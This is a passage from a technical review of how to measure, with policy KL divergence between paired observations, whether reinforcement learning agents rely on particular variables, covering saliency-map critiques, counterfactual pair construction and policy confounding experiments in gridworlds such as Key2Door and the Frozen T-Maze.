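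A report that gives an average should also state which episodes the inputs came from, how often each state occurred and, for a variable with more than two values, how much weight each value received. Suau's 100 evaluation episodes per cell are a good start, but the average for a cell that the agent visits in every episode is based on more data than the average for a cell it reaches only twice.

The measured divergence should also be compared with a baseline. Suau and colleagues included a map of the network before training, on which the divergences are on the order of $10^{-6}$. This shows that the larger values on later maps come from training. However, this baseline is easy to exceed, because an untrained network tends to give nearly the same probabilities for any input. A stricter baseline would use the same checkpoint and change a variable irrelevant to the task, which would show how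 much the policy reacts to changes in general.

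## How the pairs of observations are built

A policy KL measures the effect of one variable only if the two inputs differ in that variable and nothing else. If an edit meant only to remove the key also moves the agent one cell to the left, the KL can still be computed, but it includes the effect of the move, and its value alone doesn't show that the pair was bad.

### Three ways to make a pair

The simplest method is to edit a stored observation that the agent received, for example by flipping the key bit in "location 6, with key". This is easy when the input lists its variables separately, and it can also work for images with a suitable layout. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a strategy game in which the agent received seven greyscale layers, with small forts on one and big forts on another. They could shrink a fort by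 moving its pixels from the big-fort layer to the small-fort layer, or remove a tank by setting its pixels to zero. With an ordinary screenshot, they would have had to repaint part of the scene.

Another method is to search recordings of the agent for two real states that differ in the variable, but a good agent's recordings rarely contain such a pair. In Key2Door, for example, a well-trained agent almost always has the key at location 6. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways to reach states that an agent normally avoids: making it take a few random actions, starting it from a position that a human player reached, or letting it take over midway through another agent's game. These methods produce unusual states but don't match them with ordinary states that are otherwise the same. Two video game screens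 that differ in an enemy's position, for instance, will usually also differ in the score and the player's position.

The third method is to change the state inside the simulator and let it draw a new observation. If the experimenter moves an enemy, the simulator also redraws the background where the enemy used to be. Witty and colleagues wrote a version of the Atari game Amidar for this purpose, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used Toybox, a set of Atari games with adjustable internal states. Agents for these games usually receive several recent frames at once, so the experimenter has to redraw all of them, or the enemy will appear to jump.

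In the 2025 version of Key2Door, all three methods produce the same pair because the observation contains only the location and the key bit. They produce different pairs when the input is an image or a history.

### Agents with memory

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees the coloured signal only in the starting cell, and its network receives a stack of the past ten observations. Once the agent leaves that cell, the value to flip is in an earlier frame. The signal variable takes a dummy value in every other cell, so writing "purple" into the current frame would create an input that the maze never produces. An agent on the shortest path reaches a goal in about eight steps, while the signal is still in the stack. If it took ten steps or more, the signal would drop out of the stack and there would be nothing to flip.

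Suau and colleagues left the rest of the stack unchanged, so both inputs describe the same walk through the maze. If they had restarted the maze with the other signal and let the agent walk freely, it might have taken the other path, and the inputs would then have differed in location as well.

Sometimes an experimenter can't build a pair by changing a single value. The 2023 version of Key2Door, for example, hides the key from the agent, so to take the key away, the experimenter has to write an alternative history in which the agent never visits the key's cell. The two histories must therefore differ in several locations.

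Instead of a stack, a recurrent network carries a summary of the past, called the hidden state, and updates it with each observation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad \text{with action probabilities } \pi(a \mid h_t)$$

An experimenter can change the signal in the first observation $o_0$, feed the network the rest of the original history, and compare the action probabilities at step $t$ with those from the unchanged history. This tests whether the early signal still affects the agent's choice through its memory. A divergence of zero between the two distributions can mean that the network has lost the signal, or that it retains the signal but doesn't use it for this action.

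The alternative to replay is to edit $h_t$ directly, which measures whether the action would change if the memory held something else. Suppose the hidden state no longer encodes the signal by the fourth cell, but the layers that choose the action would still respond to the signal if it were there. Replay then gives a divergence of zero, while editing may give a large one. Replay is the better test of whether the agent still relies on the signal, and it is the closest equivalent of flipping a bit in the stack. Editing also requires the experimenter to know how the hidden state encodes the signal, and it may produce a hidden state that no history would produce. Copying the hidden state from a run with the other signal avoids inventing a value, but it also copies everything else stored in that state.

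Atrey and colleagues studied agents without recurrent memory. They warn that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on recurrent agents, because those agents can memorize. Changes from earlier interventions can accumulate in the agent's hidden state, so an experimenter should start each pair from an unaltered copy of the original history.

### Changing the picture or changing the game

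An Atari game keeps an internal state, draws a screen from it, and passes the screen to the agent's network. Most saliency methods alter the screen after the game has drawn it, for example by blurring a patch. Atrey and colleagues object that the game itself could never have drawn the resulting image. They distinguish three kinds of intervention by what changes:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
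|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Teleporting the player to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes relevant parts of the system other than its target. For a policy KL, the chosen variable is supposed to change, and the risk is that the intervention changes something else too. A semantics-preserving intervention is useful for checking that the policy stays the same when it should.

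Atrey and colleagues were reacting to how other researchers used saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers took salient areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental evidence. For one, the researchers had only looked at maps from more runs of the game. For the other two, they had changed the scene. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, they added a pellet next to the agent's usual route, and the agent left it uneaten and carried on as it had in training.

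### Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind. They trained agents with A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy network directly, and changed the games' internal states with Toybox.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the area around it, which suggests that they have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues moved the brick pattern sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original saliency pattern. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location. This counts against a general ability to recognize tunnels, but the agent may still have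 learned to use tunnels where it usually dug them.

In Amidar, the player fills in the line segments of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Because Amidar is deterministic, the agent could have learned to choose its next move based on the score, much as an agent in Watch the Time can navigate by the clock. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, and made it count down from 3,000.

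Each change altered the rewards the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score barely changed. In the main analysis, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but in its appendix only the correlation for the fixed score has a p-value above 0.05.

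The lost rewards are evidence that the score affected the agent's play. However, the score normally rises as the player fills in segments, so these changes produced screens on which the score didn't match the board. This mismatch may have caused part of the loss.

The third explanation was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. Saliency maps made by blurring the screen gave this some support. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlations between distance and saliency were −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, a statistically significant relation remained for only one of them, and it was weaker than before. In recorded play, much else on the screen varies with an enemy's distance, so a pair of real states, one with a nearby enemy and one with a distant enemy, would differ in other ways too.

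Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to come up with explanations, then testing those explanations with experiments. Their own experiments support building pairs by changing the simulator's state, but they don't show how well policy KL works, because they measured saliency and rewards rather than the divergence between action distributions.

### Later work on altered inputs

Practice has changed only partly since then. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory, and tries to make their use more systematic. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly test an explanation by removing the features it marks as critical and measuring how much the agent's performance falls. This checks the explanation against the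 agent's behaviour, but removing features can produce an input that the environment never would.

The choice of replacement can also affect the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, notes that replacing image regions with a fixed value can distort this kind of test, and that researchers have responded by using replacements that resemble real data.

*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) compares saliency with behaviour in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers altered the texture or geometry of regions irrelevant to the task, or placed patches over them. Changes in the maps from a saliency method called ISS correlated with changes in the robot's action, with coefficients between 0.64 and 0.78. These correlations are much higher than those in the Amidar study, but the two are not directly comparable because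 the Amidar study used rewards accumulated over a game.

Other researchers use generative models to draw a screen on which the agent would choose a different action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists five papers on producing such counterfactual states. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, one method produced a screen with the main character missing, while a later one moved her to a safe part of the maze. Another method produces only states that the agent could reach by its own actions. These tools search for any change that alters the action, so they are better at suggesting variables to test than at isolating one. Only 55 of the survey's 238 papers on explaining agents compare their method with another, so it is also hard to tell which tools work best.

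### Inputs that the agent never meets

Atrey and colleagues point out that a network's function may not be well defined for inputs it didn't receive in training. This objection applies to all this work, and to policy KL as well. For example, covering the ball in Breakout with a black square removes the ball but also adds a shape the agent has never seen. If the action probabilities then change, the cause may be the strangeness of the image, in which case we learn little from the change about the agent's normal behaviour.

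A test of out-of-trajectory generalization has to use states that the policy doesn't visit. In Key2Door, the trained agent always has the key when it reaches location 6 on its usual path, so an experimenter who used only inputs from that path couldn't tell whether the agent still uses the key bit there. Suau and colleagues emphasize that the alternative trajectories in their tests are possible and even probable in the original environment.

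The network may also have learned from these states earlier in training, when the agent moved more randomly and sometimes reached location 6 without the key.

This reply applies only to inputs that are possible but unvisited, not to impossible ones. The agent can reach location 6 without the key by walking right from its starting cell, but it can never be at location 0 without the key, because it picks the key up automatically when it arrives. Flipping the key bit is equally easy at both locations and gives a divergence in each case, but only the divergence at location 6 describes how the agent would behave in a situation that could arise. The divergence at location 0 describes the network's response to an input that cannot occur in the corridor.

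Witty and colleagues formally define a state as reachable if some policy has more than a small probability $\alpha$ of arriving there from a permitted start. A reachable state is on-policy if the agent's own policy meets this threshold, and off-policy otherwise. A state is unreachable if no policy meets the threshold but the rules still define what would happen next. The rules don't define what would follow random pixels, and Witty and colleagues would not expect any agent to handle them well.

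Unreachable states can still be informative. In one example, Witty and colleagues filled in a single line segment of the Amidar board before the game began, which could never happen in training. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it at least as close to finishing the level. This shows a failure to generalize to a modified game rather than to another trajectory in the original one.

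The objection still largely holds for an experimenter who only wants to explain an agent's behaviour on its usual path. A large divergence shows that the agent would act differently at location 6 without the key, but it doesn't show that the key bit guides the agent in ordinary episodes, where that bit never varies at location 6.

### Variables that depend on each other

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two variables that can't be changed independently. A car has to travel a fixed distance $G$ and stop at the end. Its controller receives the car's velocity, the distance $x$ from the start and the distance $d$ to the end. Since $x + d = G$, changing $x$ without changing $d$ produces an impossible input.

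There are two ways to compare the policy before and after $x$ changes to $x'$. Leaving out the velocity, which stays the same, they are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, d) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x', d)\big)$$

and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, d) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x', G - x')\big)$$

Changing only $x$ in the observation measures the direct effect of $x$ as an input to the policy. Moving the car also changes $d$, so comparing observations before and after the move measures the total effect.

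Wang and colleagues used a controller that accelerates or brakes according to $d$ alone. The direct effect of $x$ on its action is therefore zero. When they let $d$ change along with $x$, both distances had the same importance, which peaked at about 0.5 around the moment when the car began to brake. (They measured the change in acceleration per unit of change in the variable, rather than a KL divergence.)

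They regard the total effect as the better explanation because moving the car changes what the controller does. It would be misleading in a test for spurious features, though, since it attributes to $x$ an effect that passes through $d$. The direct effect correctly shows that the controller does not use $x$, even though the input is impossible. This result is easy to trust when the controller's formula is known, but a neural network's output may be unpredictable when the distances are inconsistent. The network may also get the same information from either input, in which case changing only one can hide its reliance on both.

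To calculate total effects, an experimenter has to know which variables influence which others. Wang and colleagues take this causal graph as given and estimate the strength of its links from data. They acknowledge that their models may struggle with images, where many features interact in complex ways. A simulator can handle some of these dependencies, since it redraws everything that depends on the altered state. But if the simulator stores two related quantities separately, the experimenter still has to change both.

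### Choosing the variables and checking the pair

All of these methods require the experimenter to choose a variable in advance. If the experimenter tests only the key bit and finds a policy KL of zero, the agent may still rely on the clock. In a gridworld one can test every variable, but a screenshot doesn't come with a list of variables. Atrey and colleagues point out that the features an agent has learned may also not match the objects people see. Saliency maps help by suggesting variables to test. The researchers were surprised to find the Amidar score so salient, and might not have tested it otherwise.

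Before interpreting the divergence for a pair, an experimenter should do the following:

- Compare the complete inputs, including any earlier frames, and list every difference between them.
- Decide whether variables that depend on the chosen one should change with it, and report the decision.
- Find a sequence of actions that leads from a normal starting state to each member of the pair. If there is none, report that the pair includes an impossible input.
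- For a recurrent agent, state whether the test replays an altered history or edits the hidden state, and start each test from a clean copy.
- Make the same kind of edit to something irrelevant to the task, to see how strongly the policy reacts to the editing itself.

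## What the measurement found in three gridworlds

Suau and colleagues published policy KL maps for one environment, the Frozen T-Maze. Suau later made maps for three environments and used them to compare two ways of training.

### The Frozen T-Maze and Diversion

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal in its starting cell and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every other time step. The agent always observes its location but has to remember the colour.

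Each goal has several shortest routes. An agent might settle on an upper route for green and a lower route for purple. If these routes share no cell after the start, the agent can tell the signal from its location, so it can forget the signal after its first move. If the routes do share a cell, the agent still needs the signal there to know which goal to head for.

For the evaluation, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze. The ice makes an agent in the upper cell slip to the lower one, and vice versa. A slip has the same effect as two moves down or up, which the agent could also make in the training maze. After a slip, an agent that relies on location alone should head for the wrong goal.

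Diversion has two rows and seven columns. The observation has eight bits, seven for the column and one for the row. The best route stays in the top row, so the row bit never changes along it. In the evaluation, a diversion sign halfway along forces the agent into the bottom row. This task needs no memory, so an agent that fails to adapt is ignoring something in its current observation.

The third environment is Key2Door, the corridor in which the agent fetches a key before going to the door. The two papers use the same three environments but differ in several details:

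| | Suau and colleagues | Suau |
|---|---|---|
| Key2Door observation | Location only | Location and key bit |
| Key2Door start in training | Leftmost cell | Location 2 |
| Frozen T-Maze input | Last 10 observations | Last 30 observations |
| Cost of a time step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate for PPO | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| Environments with policy KL maps | Frozen T-Maze | All three |

These differences make it unwise to compare returns or divergences across the two papers. Each paper's own comparisons are unaffected.

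### How reliance on the signal moved

Suau and colleagues mapped how switching the signal from green to purple affected a PPO agent before training and after 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 steps. They left out the two goal cells, where the agent takes no actions.

Before training, the signal had almost no effect on the agent's action probabilities in any cell. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell. This effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000, while the effect in the starting cell kept growing. Suau and colleagues concluded that the trained agent uses the signal for its first move and relies only on its location after that.

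The map at 10,000 steps shows that the agent relied on the signal in the top right cell, but the map at the end of training shows no reliance there. This is what one would expect if the agent had settled on separate routes by then. The final map alone couldn't show whether the agent had lost that reliance or never had it.

The growth at the starting cell is harder to interpret, because the divergence increases as the agent becomes more confident. With two actions, an agent that moves up with probability 0.9 when the signal is green and 0.1 when it is purple has a policy KL of 1.76 nats. If training sharpens these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the policy KL rises to 4.50 nats, although the agent was already choosing its first move mainly by the signal. The map is therefore evidence that the agent uses the signal at the start, but not necessarily that its reliance on the signal grew much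 during training.

### What happened to the returns

In all three environments, the PPO agents' evaluation returns at first rose along with their training returns, then fell once the agents had settled on a route. These returns are averages over ten agents trained separately with different random seeds.

DQN agents kept performing optimally in both versions of each environment long after they had found the best policy. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes data from earlier, more varied policies. In the 2023 version of the paper, Suau and colleagues explain that the small gap between DQN's training and evaluation returns came from the longer routes in the evaluation environments.

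In the Frozen T-Maze, the DQN agents chose the correct goal after a slip, so the information they needed must still have been in the stack of observations. This also rules out a simpler explanation for PPO's failure, that a slip lengthened the route enough for the signal to drop out of the stack before the agent had to choose.

Suau and colleagues then changed how varied the training data were. When they cut DQN's replay buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, its evaluation return in the Frozen T-Maze fell. With the small buffer, the return did not fall if the agent kept exploring with 10% random actions. PPO also maintained its evaluation return if random actions replaced 20% of the agent's choices.

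More randomness helped in Diversion too, but it did not solve the problem in Key2Door. Suau's later calculations for his version of the corridor suggest that the noise rarely produces the experience the agent lacks, which is reaching location 6 without the key. If random actions replace 20% of a perfect agent's choices, half of those actions will still be the best ones, so the agent takes the best action 90% of the time. At that rate, it has the key on about 999 of every 1,000 visits to location 6.

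Suau and colleagues published no policy KL maps for the agents they trained with added noise. If the noise helped PPO by keeping the signal useful, the divergence in the top right cell should have stayed high in those agents. They could have tested this by making a map, with little extra work.

### Training on Q-values or advantages

Suau used the same measurement to ask whether a standard part of many training algorithms protects agents from policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods make the actions that an agent has tried more or less likely, by an amount that depends on how well each action turned out. One measure of this is the action's Q-value. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the expected return of the state:

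$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the average Q-value in state $s$, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it. Researchers usually subtract it to reduce noise in training.

Suau trained agents on Q-values and on advantages, using PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, and averaged the results over ten seeds. In all three environments, the PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both training and evaluation, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in evaluation. REINFORCE gave similar results.

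He then measured policy KL with a different kind of pair in each environment:

| Environment | Observation pair | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Key2Door | The same location with and without the key | Agents trained on Q-values rely less on the key |
| Frozen T-Maze | The same stack of 30 observations, with the signal bit flipped | By the end, the signal matters to the agent trained on Q-values almost only at the start, but to the agent trained on advantages throughout the maze |
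| Diversion | The same column in the top and bottom rows | Similar to the other two |

The maps for Key2Door and the Frozen T-Maze cover three checkpoints, at 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps.

Suau also noticed that in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on Q-values ended up always taking the top path for green and the bottom path for purple, while the agent trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes.

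If an agent's routes for green and purple overlap, its location doesn't reveal the signal, so the signal remains useful. Training on advantages may have preserved the agent's reliance on the signal by changing the weight of individual experiences, as Suau argues. It may also have done so indirectly, by keeping the agent from settling on one route. The maps fit both explanations, and both could be true. Training the two kinds of agent on the same recorded experience would help distinguish them.

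### The proposed mechanism

Suau's explanation starts from a value estimate that leaves out part of the state. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the variables that this estimate keeps. The advantage is then the Q-value of the full state and action minus the average value of all states that look the same under $\Phi$. He proves that

$$A^\pi_\Phi(s,a) = \big(1 - P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde Q\big)$$

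Here $P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is the probability of this state and action among all those with the same $\Phi(s)$, and $\tilde Q$ is the average Q-value of the others, weighted by their probabilities.

The average value is $pQ + (1-p)\tilde Q$, where $p$ is the probability of the state and action in question, $Q$ is their value, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of all the other combinations. Subtracting this average from $Q$ gives the advantage, $(1-p)(Q-\tilde Q)$. A common combination of state and action therefore gets a smaller advantage than a rare one that differs from its alternatives by the same amount.

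Suau gives an example at location 6 in Key2Door, using a value estimate that ignores the key. Moving right there has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it under any policy, but the advantages change as the policy improves. The table shows Suau's advantages for a random policy and for one that takes the best action nine times in ten. The last two columns follow from his figures by the theorem.

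| Moving right at location 6 | Policy | Advantage | $1-P$ | $Q-\tilde Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | Random | 0.305 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| With the key | Best action 90% of the time | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Without the key | Random | −0.695 | 0.92 | −0.76 |
| Without the key | Best action 90% of the time | −0.994 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

Under the better policy, moving right without the key has an advantage about 166 times as large in magnitude as moving right with it. An agent trained on advantages can therefore learn more from a rare mistake than from another routine success. When an agent trains on Q-values instead, the success has weight 1 and the mistake has weight 0, so the mistake contributes nothing to the update.

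The table shows that this is due only partly to the factor $1-P$, which Suau considers the main cause. As the policy improves, the factor for moving right with the key falls almost sixfold, while the difference in value falls about ninefold. The difference in value falls because a good agent that turns left with the key soon turns round again and so loses little. Without the key, most of the change also comes from the difference in value.

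### Why the average update hides the difference

Subtracting the average value doesn't change the exact policy gradient, the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. This follows from the fact that action probabilities always sum to 1. For any number $b$ that does not depend on the action,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

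The choice matters only because training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. Suau's values for the better policy can illustrate this. Consider an agent at location 6 with the key that moves right with probability 0.9. A policy-gradient sample changes the gap between the logits for right and left by an amount proportional to the following:

| Sampled move | Probability | Training on Q-values | Training on advantages |
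|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | +0.100 | +0.0006 |
| Left | 0.1 | −0.855 | +0.040 |
| Average | | +0.0045 | +0.0045 |

The updates are identical on average but very different individually. In ten visits to location 6, there is a 35% chance that the agent moves right every time. If it does, training on Q-values increases the gap by a total of 1, while training on advantages increases it by only 0.006. A larger gap also makes the agent less likely to move left next time, so large corrections become rarer. Suau takes this point from earlier work on policy gradients, which found that the choice of baseline could make agents commit to an action too soon.

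Updates that favour moving right with the key can also make the agent more likely to move right without it, because the network uses many of the same weights in both situations. There are few samples from visits without the key to counteract this.

Advantages can be misleading in some rare states, though. With the better policy, turning left without the key is correct and has a Q-value of 0.759. The average value at location 6 is 0.994, because the agent almost always has the key there, so the correct move gets an advantage of −0.235. This is still much higher than the −0.994 for moving right, and over many samples the agent learns to prefer turning left, but a single sample of the correct move makes it slightly less likely.

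This problem arises because the value estimate in the example ignores the key. If the value network still used the key, the average value without the key would be 0.683. Turning left would then have an advantage of 0.076, and moving right an advantage of −0.683. The value network and the policy network may retain different variables, so the figures in Suau's example don't necessarily describe the updates his agents received.

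### Normalization and batch size

Many implementations normalize advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes training less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, but it removes information about how large the advantages were. A batch of routine successes with tiny advantages ends up with the same spread as a batch that contains an important mistake.

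In Suau's Key2Door experiment, PPO agents with normalized advantages did poorly in the evaluation environment, unlike those without normalization. He concludes that normalization removes the scaling effect. Some of the effect remains within a batch, since a rare large advantage is still larger than the rest. But normalization enlarges the updates from batches that contain nothing unusual, which are almost all of the batches in a well-trained agent.

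Normalization may also explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. PPO normally trains on advantages, yet the PPO agents of Suau and colleagues failed in all three evaluation environments. Suau and colleagues used Stable Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library that normalizes advantages in PPO by default. They don't list changing this setting, so their agents probably trained on normalized advantages. The papers also use different learning rates and environments, so normalization may not explain the whole difference.

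Suau also compared batches of 32, 512 and 1,024 samples for agents trained on Q-values, since a larger batch is more likely to contain rare states. Larger batches seemed to help in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

Even 1,024 samples may contain very little of the missing experience. The shortest successful episode in Key2Door takes nine steps, one of them at location 6, so a batch of 1,024 includes about 114 visits to that location. If the agent lacks the key on one visit in a thousand, only about one batch in nine contains such a visit. The benefit of a large batch may come mostly from earlier in training, when visits without the key are more common, or from its smaller random fluctuations.

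Suau did not publish policy KL maps for either experiment. The returns show that normalization and batch size affect how well agents perform away from their usual routes, but not whether this is because they change how much the agents rely on the key.

### Where the best action depends on the variable

A high policy KL is desirable only if the agent should act differently when the variable changes. Key2Door is the clearest case, because at locations 1 to 6 the agent should move right with the key and left without it. A low policy KL at any of these locations is therefore a fault. Locations 3 to 6 are the ones to check for policy confounding, because an agent that ignored the key at locations 1 and 2 would also fail in training.

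In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent needs the signal at the right-hand end to choose the correct goal. Earlier on, one move may lie on a shortest route to either goal, so an agent could ignore the signal there, use it at the end and still act perfectly. Low policy KL in the middle of the maze would then be harmless. The loss of reliance on the signal in the top right cell matters more, because an agent that had slipped on the ice might need the signal there.

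For the same reason, high policy KL throughout the maze does not by itself show that the agent trained on advantages has a better policy. The agent may be using the signal to choose between equally short routes, which neither helps nor harms it. It still uses the signal near the goals, which does count in its favour.

In Diversion, the row matters because the agent has to get back to the top row to reach the goal. But an agent in the bottom row can often move right first and go up later without lengthening its route. It has to act differently from an agent in the top row only at the last point where it can still go up in time. A good agent may therefore have low policy KL in most columns, as long as it has high policy KL in at least one column between the diversion and the end.

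Averaging the maps over all cells would give a high score to an agent that uses the signal in many places where it makes no difference, and a lower score to an agent that uses it only where needed. It is better to identify the cells where the best action changes with the signal and report those separately.

### Could saturation explain the low values?

The agents trained on Q-values in the Frozen T-Maze became nearly deterministic, so saturation could explain some of the low divergences. This is a serious problem in cells where the same action is best for both signals, because a confident agent will have almost no policy KL there, while one that spreads its probabilities over several good routes can have much more. Part of the contrast between the two maps may therefore come from a difference in confidence.

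Saturation can't excuse a low divergence where the best actions differ, however. Consider an agent that moves right with probability 0.99 at location 6 when it has the key. If it were at least as likely to move left as right without the key, its policy KL would have to be at least 0.64 nats. For two actions, the general minimum is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \geq \ln 2 - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the policy with the key. A confident agent that responds correctly to the missing key must have a large policy KL. If the divergence is close to zero, the agent will almost certainly make the wrong move, whether or not the key still affects its logits.

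The low values at these locations are therefore good evidence that the agents' behaviour no longer depends on the variable as it should, but weaker evidence that the network has discarded it. Publishing the action probabilities for each pair, or at least their entropy, would show which divergences are too small for correct behaviour.

The agents' different routes are another reason to compare the two maps cautiously. Suau averaged the divergence over the histories each agent produced. An agent that wanders through the maze produces a wider range of histories than one that always takes the same two routes, so the same cell on the two maps may represent different inputs. Testing both networks on the same set of histories would remove this difference.

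### How the returns and divergences support each other

Policy KL measures only how much the action distribution changes, so the evaluation returns help to interpret the maps. A large divergence could mean that losing the key makes the agent turn back, as it should, or that it makes the agent choose a wrong action. The agents trained on advantages get good returns in the evaluation environments, which suggests that they generally respond usefully.

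The maps also narrow down why the other agents fail. A poor return after a slip on the ice could mean that the agent has stopped using the signal or that it can't handle the unusual sequence of locations. The policy KL test changes only the signal, so a low divergence near the goals suggests that the agent has stopped using it.

Recording which goal the agent reaches after slipping would be a more direct test than average returns, which make it hard to distinguish an agent that relies on location alone from one that is confused. The first should consistently choose the wrong goal, while the second might choose each goal about half the time or reach neither.

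In Suau's averages over ten seeds, the training method with more reliance on the relevant variable also has better returns. The averages don't show whether the individual agents with the highest policy KL in the important cells generalized best. Comparing policy KL with evaluation return for each trained agent would test this. A close relation would make policy KL more useful for predicting failures.

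### Limits of the evidence

Suau and colleagues describe the gridworlds as teaching examples and leave open how much policy confounding affects more realistic tasks. Suau uses the same environments and draws no conclusion about whether advantages help in complex or high-dimensional ones. He also says training on advantages doesn't guarantee a causal state representation.

His theorem also assumes that the Q-values depend on the full state, as they do when the algorithm estimates them from the returns that followed each action. If the Q-values also come from a network that ignores the key, they are the same whether or not the agent has the key, and the theorem doesn't hold in its current form. PPO usually combines observed rewards with the value network's predictions, so it only partly satisfies this assumption.

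Lan, Zhang and Hsieh found in 2023 that well-trained agents performed poorly in simulated movement tasks when they started from states that their own policies would not normally reach. Suau and colleagues cite this result and interpret it as a simple form of policy confounding. The result supports the concern about generalization, but the study didn't test whether policy KL can identify the cause.

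As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the policy KL maps or a follow-up that applies them to policy confounding in a larger environment. A replication would need little computing power, since each of Suau's training runs took less than five minutes on a laptop.

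## What the measurement can and cannot say about the representation

Suau's claims are about what an agent's representation keeps, while the policy KL compares only the action distributions computed from that representation. A non-zero divergence supports a firm but narrow conclusion about the representation, while a divergence of zero supports much less. Neither result shows whether the variable matters in the environment.

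### The inference that holds

A policy network computes its action probabilities in stages. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes how to read such a network as a state representation: the values in a hidden layer are the representation, and the remaining layers compute the output from them. Write $\phi(x)$ for the hidden values the network computes from an input $x$, and $f$ for the remaining layers. Then

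$$\pi(\cdot \mid x) = f(\phi(x))$$

Suppose that two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have the same representation, so $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$. It follows that

$$\pi(\cdot \mid x) = f(\phi(x)) = f(\phi(x')) = \pi(\cdot \mid x')$$

and the policy KL is zero. Therefore, if the policy KL is not zero, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ must differ. In other words, the representation separates the pair.

The proof assumes that everything the policy uses passes through $\phi$, so it doesn't apply if a connection bypasses the layer. It also assumes that $\phi$ is deterministic, which isn't true under dropout, where random units are switched off, unless the experimenter disables it. The result is weaker if the layer is random by design. In that case, the divergence between the overall action distributions can't exceed the divergence between the two distributions of hidden values.

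The same argument applies to an agent's memory. Suppose an experimenter replays a recurrent agent's history with only the first signal changed. If the two hidden states were equal at step 4, they would stay equal, because the later observations are the same in both runs. A non-zero divergence at step 8 therefore shows that the hidden states still differed at step 4, even if the divergence at step 4 was zero.

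However, separation alone is weak evidence. Even a network with random weights will usually produce slightly different hidden values for two different inputs. The untrained network in the Frozen T-Maze had divergences of around $10^{-6}$, so strictly speaking it separated those pairs too. The size of the divergence also doesn't show how far apart the hidden values are. A difference of 0.05 in one hidden unit changes the logit gap by 5 if the unit's output weight is 100, but by only 0.005 if the weight is 0.1.

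Separation between the action distributions also does not show what the representation holds. For example, an agent at location 6 in Key2Door might move right with the key and left without it. Its last hidden layer might hold the key bit, or earlier layers might already have combined the key and the location into a single value that means "right" or "left". In either case, the action distributions differ with and without the key.

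### Why zero divergence doesn't mean the variable is gone

The simplest reason for a zero is that both inputs call for the same action. Take an agent in the Frozen T-Maze whose representation holds the signal $g$, which is +1 for green and −1 for purple, and a value $e$, which is 1 at the right-hand end of the maze and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the move to the left, suppose its logits are

$$z_{\text{right}} = 6(1-e), \qquad z_{\text{up}} = 6eg, \qquad z_{\text{down}} = -6eg$$

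In the middle of the maze, the logits are 6, 0 and 0 for either signal, so the policy KL is zero. At the end, switching the signal swaps the logits for up and down, and the policy KL is about 12 nats. The representation holds the signal in both places. A recurrent agent has to carry the signal through the middle, but an agent with a stack of observations receives it again at every step and could ignore it until the end.

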